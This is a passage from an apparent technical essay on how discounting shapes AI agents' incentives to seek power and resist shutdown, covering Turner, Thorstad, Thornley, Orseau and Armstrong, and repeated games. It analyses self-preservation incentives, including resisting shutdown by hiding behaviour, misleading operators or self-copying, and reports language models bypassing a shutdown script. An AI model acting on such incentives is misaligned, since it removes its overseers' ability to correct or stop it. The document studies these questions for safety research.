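The best-known claim about γ near one is Turner and colleagues' conjecture that optimal policies then tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. Their model contains one agent and no explicit resources. In the deterministic limit, gathering a resource cannot raise POWER, since the agent could already get it. Failing to gather it lowers POWER only if the opportunity disappears for good, for example because someone else takes the resource. The conjecture may well be true of environments with competitors, but it does not follow from the theorems.

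A low γ also does not guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that if the discount factor changes, any reward function can be replaced with one that keeps the optimal policies and values the same, much as Pitis found for a single optimal policy. Suppose that shutdown gives 0.6 per step, while the alternative is one forced step with a reward of 0, followed by a final state that gives 1 per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 avoids shutdown, because it values the alternative at 9 and shutdown at 6. An agent with γ = 0.5 chooses shutdown. But if we change the rewards to 3 for shutdown, 4 for the forced step and 5 for the final state, the agent with γ = 0.5 also values the alternative at 9 and shutdown at 6, because it now gets a reward for the step towards the final state. In the table of probabilities, a low γ reduces the share of reward functions that favour avoiding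 shutdown only because the rewards are chosen in the same way for every γ.

### Agents that do not optimise

Because real agents are seldom optimal, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property that applies to any decision procedure with an adjustable input, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if permuting the input can turn every choice of A into a choice of B. Suppose that n permutations do this for each input that favours A, and that they never produce the same new input twice. Each input that favours A then yields n inputs that favour B and that no other input yields, so every orbit contains at least n times as many inputs that favour B as favour A.

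In the Pac-Man example, staying alive offers two outcomes and death offers one, so n is 2. The following procedures choose among the outcomes when the rewards are 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

- An optimiser dies in two of the six permutations, and so does an agent that minimises reward.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, dies with probability 0.993 in two permutations and less than 0.01 in the other four.
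- A satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two permutations and has an even chance in the other four.

None of these agents tends to die. Turner and Tadepalli proved the general result for every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that always walks into the ghost, because such a procedure isn't retargetable.

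Their theorem removes the need for optimality, but it removes the need for a high γ only in some cases. For a discounting agent, an outcome is the whole discounted record of the states it visits, so one set of outcomes contains copies of another only if the paths to the final states match too. This is again the strict symmetry condition. If a decision procedure ranks only final outcomes, the paths don't matter and the theorem does not require a high γ. In their analysis of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, reward depends only on what the screen shows at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that maximises this reward tends to leave the room.

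In the shutdown example, the chance of shutdown depends on whether the procedure chooses a final outcome or a first action. An agent that picks one of the 100 final outcomes at random, and then follows a plan to reach it, shuts down 1% of the time at any distance. An agent that picks its first action at random shuts down half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first agent to someone driving to a randomly chosen destination, and the second to someone turning the steering wheel at random. A procedure that is retargetable only over immediate actions may even tend towards actions that kill the player. For example, suppose the player has five first moves and survives only by climbing down a ladder. If the reward attaches to the move itself, climbing down is best for only a fifth of the permutations of five different rewards.

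An agent also has to be able to find the distant outcomes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, did not explore well enough to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In Turner and Tadepalli's analysis, no choice of reward could make it leave, so it was not retargetable toward outcomes outside that room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better. Turner and Tadepalli argue from this that more capable training methods will tend to be more retargetable. They argue that more useful methods will too, since a good method should be able to train an agent for many different tasks.

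### Do permutations tell us about actual agents?

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicted, based on this work, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support this conclusion or anything like it.

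One of his objections is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, even if most permutations of those values would favour something else. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values gives a permutation, but we wouldn't say that this person could easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

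One reply is that the permutations describe what a designer might specify, or what training might produce, and not the psychology of a finished agent. Turner and colleagues say they do not expect anyone to build powerful agents with randomly selected goals. They worry that designers who try to write a good reward function may find it hard to avoid bad incentives. Retargetability strengthens this reply because it is a property of the training process, but it only shows that other inputs would lead to power-seeking. Counting permutations can't settle how often training actually produces such goals, which is an empirical question. Thorstad's point therefore still holds against reading "most" directly as a probability. Krakovna and Kramar have since extended the theory to trained agents.

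Turner and Tadepalli write in a note that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals only loosely, because reward changes the network during training but does not necessarily become what the agent pursues.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also challenges the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but, say, count sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the other regions offer. By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then favour entering it, at every γ. If we accept this, we have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents prefer, and the original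 argument about shutdown loses its support.

Thorstad places Dreamland one step away, but the distance does not matter to an average-reward agent. Suppose there are 9,900 Dreamland states and 99 other final states, with rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Dreamland then contains the best state for 99% of reward functions, and the average-reward agent goes there for all of them, even if the walk takes a million steps. If the walk takes fifty forced steps and the other 99 states are adjacent, an agent with γ = 0.9 practically never sets out, because the walk yields about 0.5 per step and the best adjacent state about 0.99. For a discounting agent to go to Dreamland under most reward functions, Dreamland would have to be close as well as large.

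A defender of the theorems can count the differences that goals respond to, instead of states. If an agent's goals concern the outside world, and nothing outside depends on which sheep it is counting, then all of Dreamland has the same reward and amounts to one option. Turner and Tadepalli do something similar in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge. Reward there depends on the items the player holds, and they permute the values of the items rather than the screens. For instance, swapping the values of a key and a sword can make the player leave the first room to fetch the sword.

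This seems to be the right reply to Dreamland, and it preserves shutdown avoidance for many goals about the outside world. However, the conclusion now depends on an assumption about what the agent's goals concern, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed to need so few assumptions of that kind.

### From keeping options open to disempowering people

An agent that reliably preserves its options need not harm anyone. Thorstad points out that POWER is about how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save whales or benefit humanity can use it too. Resistance to shutdown explains why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop, but not why it would be dangerous. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, writing that they do not yet formally understand whether or when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents.

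According to Thorstad, Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* goes further. Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may favour choices that keep options open, but says that disempowering humanity might remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to preserve options is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Gallow argues that we can't show that agents will seek power in a worrying sense without more substantive assumptions about what they want.

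One reply is that people can switch an agent off, so they threaten all of its later options. Whether this threat outweighs what the agent would lose by disempowering them depends on its reward function and on how hard it is to avoid shutdown by other means, neither of which appears in the permutation argument.

How much an agent would sacrifice for more options depends partly on what else it values. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Whether such values restrain an artificial agent depends partly on how it adds up rewards. A one-time penalty for robbery can deter a discounting agent, but it won't deter an average-reward agent if the robbery permanently raises its average reward. If the agent instead permanently disempowers people and loses reward on every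 step that they remain disempowered, the loss lowers its average reward and could outweigh the reward from its additional options.

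## Shutdown incentives under each criterion

The power-seeking theorems are about how many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They don't measure how much reward an agent would give up to stay on, but we can calculate the maximum for a fixed reward function. Suppose the agent gets a reward of v > 0 per step while running and 0 at every step after shutdown. An operator will shut it down at the next step unless it accepts a one-off loss of reward now.

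### The price of staying on

Avoiding shutdown preserves the rewards from the next step onwards, which a discounting agent values at γv + γ²v + … = γv/(1−γ). It will give up at most this much reward to avoid shutdown: 9v at γ = 0.9, 99v at γ = 0.99 and 999v at γ = 0.999. An average-reward agent will give up any finite amount, because avoiding shutdown raises its average reward from 0 to v. An overtaking agent will too, because the extra rewards eventually make up for any one-off loss. Turner and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from Corollary 6.14 about average-optimal agents, for most reward functions.

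The largest penalty a discounting agent will accept for resisting shutdown is proportional to the chance that resistance succeeds. If that chance is 1%, an agent with γ = 0.99 will accept a penalty of at most 0.99v for trying, so a penalty equal to one step's reward deters it. No one-off penalty deters the average-reward or overtaking agent, however small the chance of success.

A large enough recurring penalty deters all three agents from guarding their off switches. Suppose an agent incurs a penalty c on every step, starting now, to guard its switch. Staying on is worthwhile for the discounting agent if c is below γv, and for the average-reward and overtaking agents if c is below v. At γ = 0.99, these limits differ by only 1%.

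### Delays and pauses

Sometimes an agent can postpone shutdown but not prevent it. A delay of T steps brings T extra rewards of v each, which a discounting agent values at γv(1−γ^T)/(1−γ). This is less than Tv, the most reward an overtaking agent would give up for the delay. An average-reward agent gains nothing from the delay, because its long-run average reward is 0 either way.

| Agent | 10-step delay | 100-step delay | 1,000-step delay | Permanent prevention |
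|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 5.9v | 9.0v | 9.0v | 9v |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | 9.5v | 62.8v | 99.0v | 99v |
| Overtaking | 10v | 100v | 1,000v | any finite cost |
| Average reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | any finite cost |

An agent with γ = 0.9 gains almost as much from delaying shutdown by 100 steps as from preventing it permanently. An average-reward agent gets none of the benefit of permanent prevention from the same delay, because 100 steps don't change the long-run average.

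The same figures apply to a pause of T steps after which the agent resumes its work, because the pause removes the same T rewards. An average-reward agent has no strict reason either to resist such a pause or to allow it, because neither the pause nor a finite loss of reward from disabling the off switch changes its gain. Its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. If it breaks them by bias, it will give up to Tv in reward to avoid the pause, as an overtaking agent will.

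An average-reward agent's indifference to pauses also disappears if they recur regularly or might become permanent. If the operator pauses it for one hour in every 24, its gain falls by v/24, and it would give up any finite amount of reward to end the practice. A single pause with a one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody restarts the agent lowers its expected gain by v/1,000. Real pauses probably always carry some such risk.

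A delay in shutdown may matter a great deal to the operator, because the agent can do damage in the meantime. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down, and acknowledges that this definition permits temporary resistance.

### What the shutdown state pays

These figures assume that the agent earns more reward by running than by being shut down. In an ordinary Markov decision process, only the differences between rewards affect the agent's choices. Subtracting 1 from every reward, including the reward for shutdown, lowers the value of every policy by 1/(1−γ), so the agent's choices stay the same. But if the reward for shutdown stays at 0 while the other rewards fall, the agent can switch from avoiding shutdown to seeking it.

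Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied death in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer can run. AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They proved that a reward-maximising agent then acts as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0, although nobody chose that value. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when it can earn a positive reward by surviving. If rewards run from −1 to 0, death is the best possible outcome, and such an agent seeks it when all other rewards are negative.

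The criterion then determines how much reward the agent would give up to shut down immediately. At a reward of −0.4 per step, a discounting agent with γ = 0.99 would give up as much as 39.6, and an average-reward agent would give up any finite amount. If rewards change sign over time, the discount factor can also determine whether the agent prefers to shut down. For example, INVEST is worth −0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 98.9 at γ = 0.99, so an agent whose only alternative was shutdown with a reward of 0 would shut down at γ = 0.9 and invest at γ = 0.99.

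Martin and colleagues suggest negative rewards as a possible tripwire, because they would lead an agent to destroy itself once it was capable of doing so. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. For example, it would have a reason to provoke its operators into shutting it down.

The incentive also depends on how often shutdown gives its reward. Turner and colleagues treated shutdown as an absorbing state that gives its reward on every step. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, treated it as a terminal state that gives its reward once. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses between shutdown and one other state, where it will stay for ever, and we draw the two rewards independently from the same uniform distribution. The table shows the chance that shutdown is better.

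| Range of rewards | Shutdown pays once | Shutdown pays on every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 to 0 | 99.5% | 50% |

If the agent receives the shutdown reward on every step, it compares two per-step rewards, and neither option has an advantage. If it receives the shutdown reward only once, it compares that single reward with a stream whose total value is a hundred times its per-step reward. It then mostly avoids shutdown when rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. A claim about the share of goals that favour shutdown therefore means little unless we know whether shutdown is rewarded once or on every step, and where zero lies on the reward scale.

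### When the discount stands for a risk

A discount factor of 0.99 can represent a 1% chance per step that someone stops the agent. If the agent earns a reward of v per step until it is stopped, and maximises its undiscounted total reward, it expects 100v. Halving the risk to 0.5% would raise this to 200v, so the agent would give up as much as 100v of reward to halve it. The agent has this incentive only if its model includes the effect of its actions on the risk, which a fixed discount factor leaves out.

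If γ = 0.99 is a pure preference for earlier rewards, it doesn't represent a risk that the agent could reduce. The agent may still face a separate risk of shutdown. If that risk is 1% per step, running is worth about 50.3v, and halving the risk raises this to 66.9v. The agent will therefore give up as much as 16.6v to halve the risk, about a sixth of what the undiscounted agent would give up.

If an average-reward agent faces a constant risk of permanent shutdown, however small, it will eventually shut down, so its gain is 0. It is therefore indifferent between a risk of 1% and a risk of 0.001%, but it would give up any finite amount of reward to remove the risk entirely.

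Agents that learn from experience may also underestimate the risk, because they only ever observe their own survival. Suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to a safe world and to one with a 1% risk of death per step. After surviving 500 steps, it gives the risky world a probability of only about 0.7%, even if it lives in that world. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually follows tends to zero in this way. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. So an agent of this type might come to ignore a constant background risk of shutdown but still avoid asking its operator to shut it down.

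### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar asked whether the power-seeking results still apply once training has shaped the agent's goals. They assume that a trained agent has learned a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. They call a reward function training-compatible if it makes the agent's actions optimal in every state it visited in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with what the agent learned to do. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

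In this model, the agent then faces a new state, where it can shut down and receive a reward once, or go to other states that it never visited in training. All rewards are non-negative. Since training did not constrain the rewards of unvisited states, we can swap those rewards and still have a goal compatible with training.

Suppose that shutdown has a reward of s and is optimal, and that the agent could instead reach some state with a reward of r and keep returning to it. Let N be the discounted number of visits to that state, where a visit at step t counts as γ^(t−1). Going there is worth at least rN, so s must be at least rN. If N is greater than 1, s is greater than r (unless both are zero). Swapping the two rewards then makes going to the other state worth at least sN and shutdown worth only r, so the agent stays on.

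If n states satisfy N > 1, each goal that favours shutdown has n such exchanges. By Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For n = 9, this is at least 90%.

The condition on N does not require much patience. If the agent first reaches the state at step 10 and then stays there, N = γ⁹/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.825. That threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of less than six steps. For a state first reached at step 100, γ must be above about 0.966, and at step 1,000 it must be above about 0.995. Raising γ increases n by bringing more distant states into the count.

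These modest thresholds depend on shutdown giving a reward only once. Suppose instead that shutdown gives 0.6 on every step, and that the alternative gives nothing until step 10 and then 0.5 on every step. If we swap the two rewards, so that shutdown gives 0.5 and the alternative gives 0.6, an agent with γ = 0.9 still chooses shutdown, because 0.6 × 0.9⁹ is about 0.23, which is less than 0.5. It switches to the alternative only when γ exceeds about 0.98. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.59, the threshold would be about 0.998. It approaches 1 as the two rewards get closer, so no single γ below 1 is high enough for all rewards.

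Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to another assumption, that the agent is equally likely to learn any compatible goal. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifications they hope later work will relax.

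The objection seems right if we read n/(n+1) as a forecast. A goal that depends on general features would not stay intact if we arbitrarily swapped the rewards of two new states. But the model shows a real gap, since if training never covers shutdown, an agent's attitude to it depends entirely on how its goals generalise. Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training may help.

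### Patience and the shutdown button

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this is difficult. According to the First Theorem, under fairly weak conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. The Second Theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. For example, suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of a given length. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference between the short life and the long one in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs.

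The Third Theorem concerns patience. Let A be a life in which the agent gets i now and j later, and let S be a life in which it gets i now and then shuts down. A patient agent will give up some amount e now for a large enough gain later. Call the resulting life A⁺, which the agent prefers to A. It will also refuse an extra e now if the later loss is large enough. Call that life A⁻, which the agent likes less than A. Since its preferences are complete, there are three cases:

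- If it prefers A to S, it also prefers A⁺ to S, so it will give up e now to prevent shutdown.
- If it prefers S to A, it also prefers S to A⁻, so it will give up e now to cause shutdown.
- If it is indifferent between A and S, both conclusions follow.

Thornley describes an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. The agent is also indifferent between shutting down tomorrow and running for one more day without discovering anything. By transitivity, it prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and then shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts to prevent shutdown for a day.

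A discounting agent behaves this way whenever 101γ > 50, which means γ above about 0.495. An effective horizon of two steps is enough, and few useful agents could have a shorter one. For a delay of one day, more patience only slightly raises the number of facts the agent would give up, from about 91 at γ = 0.9 to 101 without discounting. Patience matters much more over long periods, as the table of delays shows. Thornley concludes that patience trades off against shutdownability, because a more patient agent is generally more useful but will give up more to influence the button.

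This proof does not apply to an average-reward agent, which is indifferent to any finite exchange of rewards now for rewards later and so is not patient in Thornley's sense. This is not very reassuring, because such an agent would give up any finite amount of reward to prevent shutdown permanently.

Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but doubts that we could rely on it. An agent could resist shutdown by hiding its behaviour, misleading its operators or copying itself, and an aversion learned from some of these methods might not extend to others. More patient agents would also give up more reward to find a method that the training missed. Another option is to make agents impatient on purpose. There is a limit to how much reward a discounting agent would give up to interfere, but Thornley thinks this option's success would depend on whether people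 can ensure that interfering loses the agent more reward than it is willing to give up.

### Shutdown requests as evidence

Thorstad replies that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request may change what the agent believes, since people who urgently want to stop it probably expect harm if it continues. An agent that cares about that harm may then prefer to shut down. It may also care about respecting the request itself. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it found in the street but would rather drop it than disobey.

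How well this works depends on the agent's criterion. Suppose a request leads the agent to believe that continuing has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If the harm would change its reward from v to −w on every later step, all three agents shut down when w is above 9v. If the harm is instead a one-off loss at the next step, an agent with γ = 0.99 shuts down only if the loss is above 1,000v. An average-reward or overtaking agent never shuts down because of a one-off loss, however large. Thorstad is mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, which is permanent, but an agent might still treat it as a one-off loss if its reward function penalises it only once.

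The reply also assumes that the agent's rewards reflect human interests to some degree, while Thornley's argument starts from the possibility that they don't. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent is still far from one that ignores emphatic warnings of catastrophe, and that defenders of the argument need to justify moving from one to the other. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the theorems to estimate the probability of disaster. It is a weaker reason not to worry about the off switch, because people would need the switch most if an agent's goals were badly wrong, and such an agent would have the least reason to heed a warning.

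### Preferences only between lives of equal length

The Third Theorem assumes complete preferences, an assumption that Thornley later proposes dropping. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent can prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today if it runs for two days in both cases. But it has no preference between either of these and running for only one day, so it lacks the chain of preferences that would lead it to make sacrifices to survive.

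The agent has no preference because the criterion leaves the two lives unranked, as it does NOW and LATER, rather than ranking them equally. Adding one fact to the longer life therefore does not make the agent choose it.

In practice, an agent is never certain how long it will run, so it has to choose between probability distributions over run lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. For example, if a wheel determines which flavour of free ice cream you get and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs won't give up anything to shift probability between them, a condition called Neutrality.

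In Thornley's example, an agent wants only to make paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown:

| Action | Chance of running for one step | Paperclips in that case | Chance of running for two steps | Paperclips in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1, then 2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0, then 2 |

Resisting shutdown gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it gives 1.2, so an agent that maximises the expected total resists. A discounting agent resists if 1.8γ > 1 + 0.2γ, or γ > 0.625. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each possible run length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at either length (1 rather than 0 for one step, and 3 rather than 2 for two), so the neutral agent allows it. It would still allow shutdown if the second step were worth two million paperclips, whereas a discounting agent would then resist at almost any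 γ. A neutral agent can therefore value later steps highly without having an incentive to prolong its run.

The guarantee applies only when resisting shutdown has some disadvantage for the agent, however small. It also covers only how long the agent itself runs. An agent that cares about paperclips made after it shuts down may still have a reason to leave behind a copy that keeps making them. *Human Control* (2023), a formal study of the shutdown problem, counts a system as off only when its subagents are off too.

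Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train this behaviour with a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. This discount applies to repetition, not to time. According to Thorstad, their agents learned in small grid worlds to vary the trajectory length almost at random while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

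Thorstad thinks a neutral agent gives up too much. In one example, pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, which gives the agent time to collect more coins. A neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they end up in jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

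Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax dodger makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it is coherent and makes no mistake by its own standards, but its users may still lose out. If a breakdown counted as the end of its life, a neutral robot would apparently spend nothing on maintenance that only made it last longer. The proposal therefore fits best where people, not the agent, are responsible for how long it runs.

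### Learning as if interruptions will stop

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, kept the agent's objective and changed what it learns from interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers value the outdoor work more.

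Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to give up reward to disable the off switch, because it expects no interruptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Armstrong also worked, explained in *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) that this differs from earlier work on indifference to changes in an agent's goals, because the operator temporarily overrides the agent's actions without changing its goals.

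Some standard learning algorithms already learn as if they will not be interrupted. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, so forced actions lower its estimates. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's problems, with γ = 0.5, a safe job pays 0.9 per step and is worth 1.8. A better job pays 1 per step and is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.8 if interruptions are frequent. Q-learning keeps choosing the better job, while Sarsa learns to avoid it. Replacing the forced action in Sarsa's update with one that the agent would have chosen fixes this.

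The result holds at every γ below one, so it does not depend on making the agent short-sighted. However, the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so they cover pauses but not permanent shutdown. The operator must also let the agent explore enough to keep learning, so the probability that an interruption takes effect can approach 1 only gradually. The method works because interruptions override the agent's choices instead of appearing to it as events in the world. An agent that learns to predict its operator, and plans with those predictions, could still find a reason to avoid being interrupted.

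Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. If a robot is interrupted at 2 a.m. every night, its owner wants it to put down anything fragile beforehand. The robot then has to expect the interruption without trying to prevent it, but an agent that acts as if interruptions will never happen cannot prepare for one.

### Resistance in language models

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some leading language models often bypassed a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems. According to Thorstad, instructions to allow shutdown greatly reduced this behaviour in most of the models that had resisted, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

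These tests do not measure a discount factor. A model may keep working because it has a task to finish and has misunderstood which instruction takes priority, without valuing future rewards at all. Even if a model did maximise a discounted sum, a single choice to resist would show only that its γ was above a threshold that depends on unknown rewards. To estimate γ, experimenters would have to know those rewards and vary both the penalty for resisting and the length of the delay to shutdown. An agent with γ = 0.9 would accept almost the same penalty for a delay of 1,000 steps as for one of 100, while an agent with γ = 0.99 would accept a penalty over 50% larger for the longer delay.

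## Cooperation and collusion among patient agents

When several agents share an environment, each has to consider how the others will respond to its actions. A patient agent may give up a reward now because, if it took the reward, the others would make it lose more later. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players play one game repeatedly and can see what everyone did before.

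### Retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect.

Suppose that the game repeats for ever, and that each player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3/(1−γ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 on every later step. Cooperating is at least as good when

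3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ), that is, when γ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

Cooperation requires more patience when the temptation to defect is larger. Aumann (2005), in *War and Peace*, describes a game in which Rowena can split money evenly with Colin, for 10 each, or take 100 and leave Colin 1. Colin can only cancel the payments, which leaves both with nothing. His threat to cancel all future payments if she takes the 100 deters Rowena only if 10/(1−γ) is at least 100, so her discount factor γ must be at least 0.9. Aumann concludes that people who want peace now may well never get it.

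Retaliation also works only if the game has no known last round. If both players know that the game ends after a million rounds, they can't be punished for defecting in the last one, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. But if γ is the chance of another round, cooperation can be stable even at γ = 0.5, when the game lasts only two rounds on average.

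### The folk theorem under each criterion

A player's reservation value is the lowest reward per step that the other players can force on it when it plays its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player can always defect. The folk theorem is, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player an average reward above its reservation value.

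The stronger versions of the theorem also require credible threats, meaning that punishing is in the punisher's interest when the time comes. Theorists call an equilibrium with such threats a perfect equilibrium. Aumann and Shapley proved a theorem of this kind for long-run averages in 1976 and published it in *Long-term competition* (1994). *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979) covers players who compare running totals.

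Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the folk theorem for discounted games. With two players, any feasible pair of average rewards that gives each player more than the other can hold them to is produced by some perfect equilibrium whenever the discount factor γ is close enough to one. For three or more players, they added a condition that lets the group reward or punish one player separately from the rest. In their counterexample, which lacks this condition, three players always receive identical rewards, so nobody can punish another player without suffering equally. Any positive average up to the maximum of 1 can be stable in this game without discounting, but no perfect equilibrium of the discounted version gives less than 1/4, however close γ is to one. The averages that are stable as γ approaches one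 can therefore differ from those that are stable without discounting, though only in rather special cases like this one.

### What makes a threat credible

Permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma is credible under all three criteria, because defecting is the best response to a player who will always defect. The criteria differ when punishing someone also lowers the punisher's own reward.

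In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, patient players can end up worse off than players who think only of the current step. Each player chooses PEACE or ATTACK. Each gets 1 if both choose PEACE and −1 if both choose ATTACK. If only one attacks, the attacker gets −2 and the victim gets 0. A player who thinks only of the current step always chooses PEACE, because it is better whatever the other does. Patient players can sustain a pattern in which both attack on a quarter of the steps, chosen by a shared random signal, so each averages 0.5 instead of 1.

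A player who ignores the signal to attack gains 1, by getting 0 instead of −1. Suppose the other player then punishes the offender by attacking for three steps while the offender chooses PEACE. The offender gets 0 per step instead of 0.5, and so loses 1.5 in total, which is more than the gain. But the punisher gets −2 per step instead of 0.5, and so loses 7.5.

Under average reward, the loss a player takes by punishing another does not matter, because it is finite. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* point out that skipping a punishment helps a player only for a finite number of steps, so the player has no reason to skip it. The player doesn't strictly gain by carrying it out either, but an equilibrium doesn't require that.

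Under overtaking, the punisher's loss of 7.5 counts, so the punisher needs a reason to punish. In Rubinstein's approach, a player who fails to punish becomes the next target. In this example, the second punishment must last 17 steps to make three steps of attacking worthwhile. A third punishment, for anyone who refuses to carry out the second, must last 87 steps, and each further one is about five times as long as the last. Overtaking players can always make the next threat large enough, because a long enough punishment outweighs any finite loss.

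Discounting limits how much reward a threat can take away. At γ = 0.99, the corresponding punishments last 3, 18 and 187 steps, but no fourth punishment could be severe enough to enforce the third. An agent loses over 200 in discounted reward by carrying out the 187-step punishment, but would lose only about 50 if it refused, even if it were punished forever.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both attack for a fixed time and then return to normal, and the punishment restarts if either deviates from it. Here one step of mutual attack is enough. A player who skips it gains 1 now but gets −1 instead of 0.5 on the next step, when the punishment restarts. The threat is therefore credible when 1.5γ > 1, or γ > 2/3. The escalating threats fail even at γ = 0.99, so how patient players have to be depends heavily on how they punish.

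Some outcomes are also stable under average reward but not under overtaking. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, while the other defects on two steps out of three. The exploited player gets 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3 and so on, an average of 1. Defecting on a step that pays 3 would give it 5 at once and 1 on every step afterwards. The average would still be 1, so an average-reward player has no reason to defect. An overtaking player has a reason, because its running total would stay at least 2 higher than if it had kept cooperating.

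### Patience does not select an outcome

Permanent retaliation can sustain several patterns in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Pattern | Average rewards | Stable when γ is at least |
|---|---|---|
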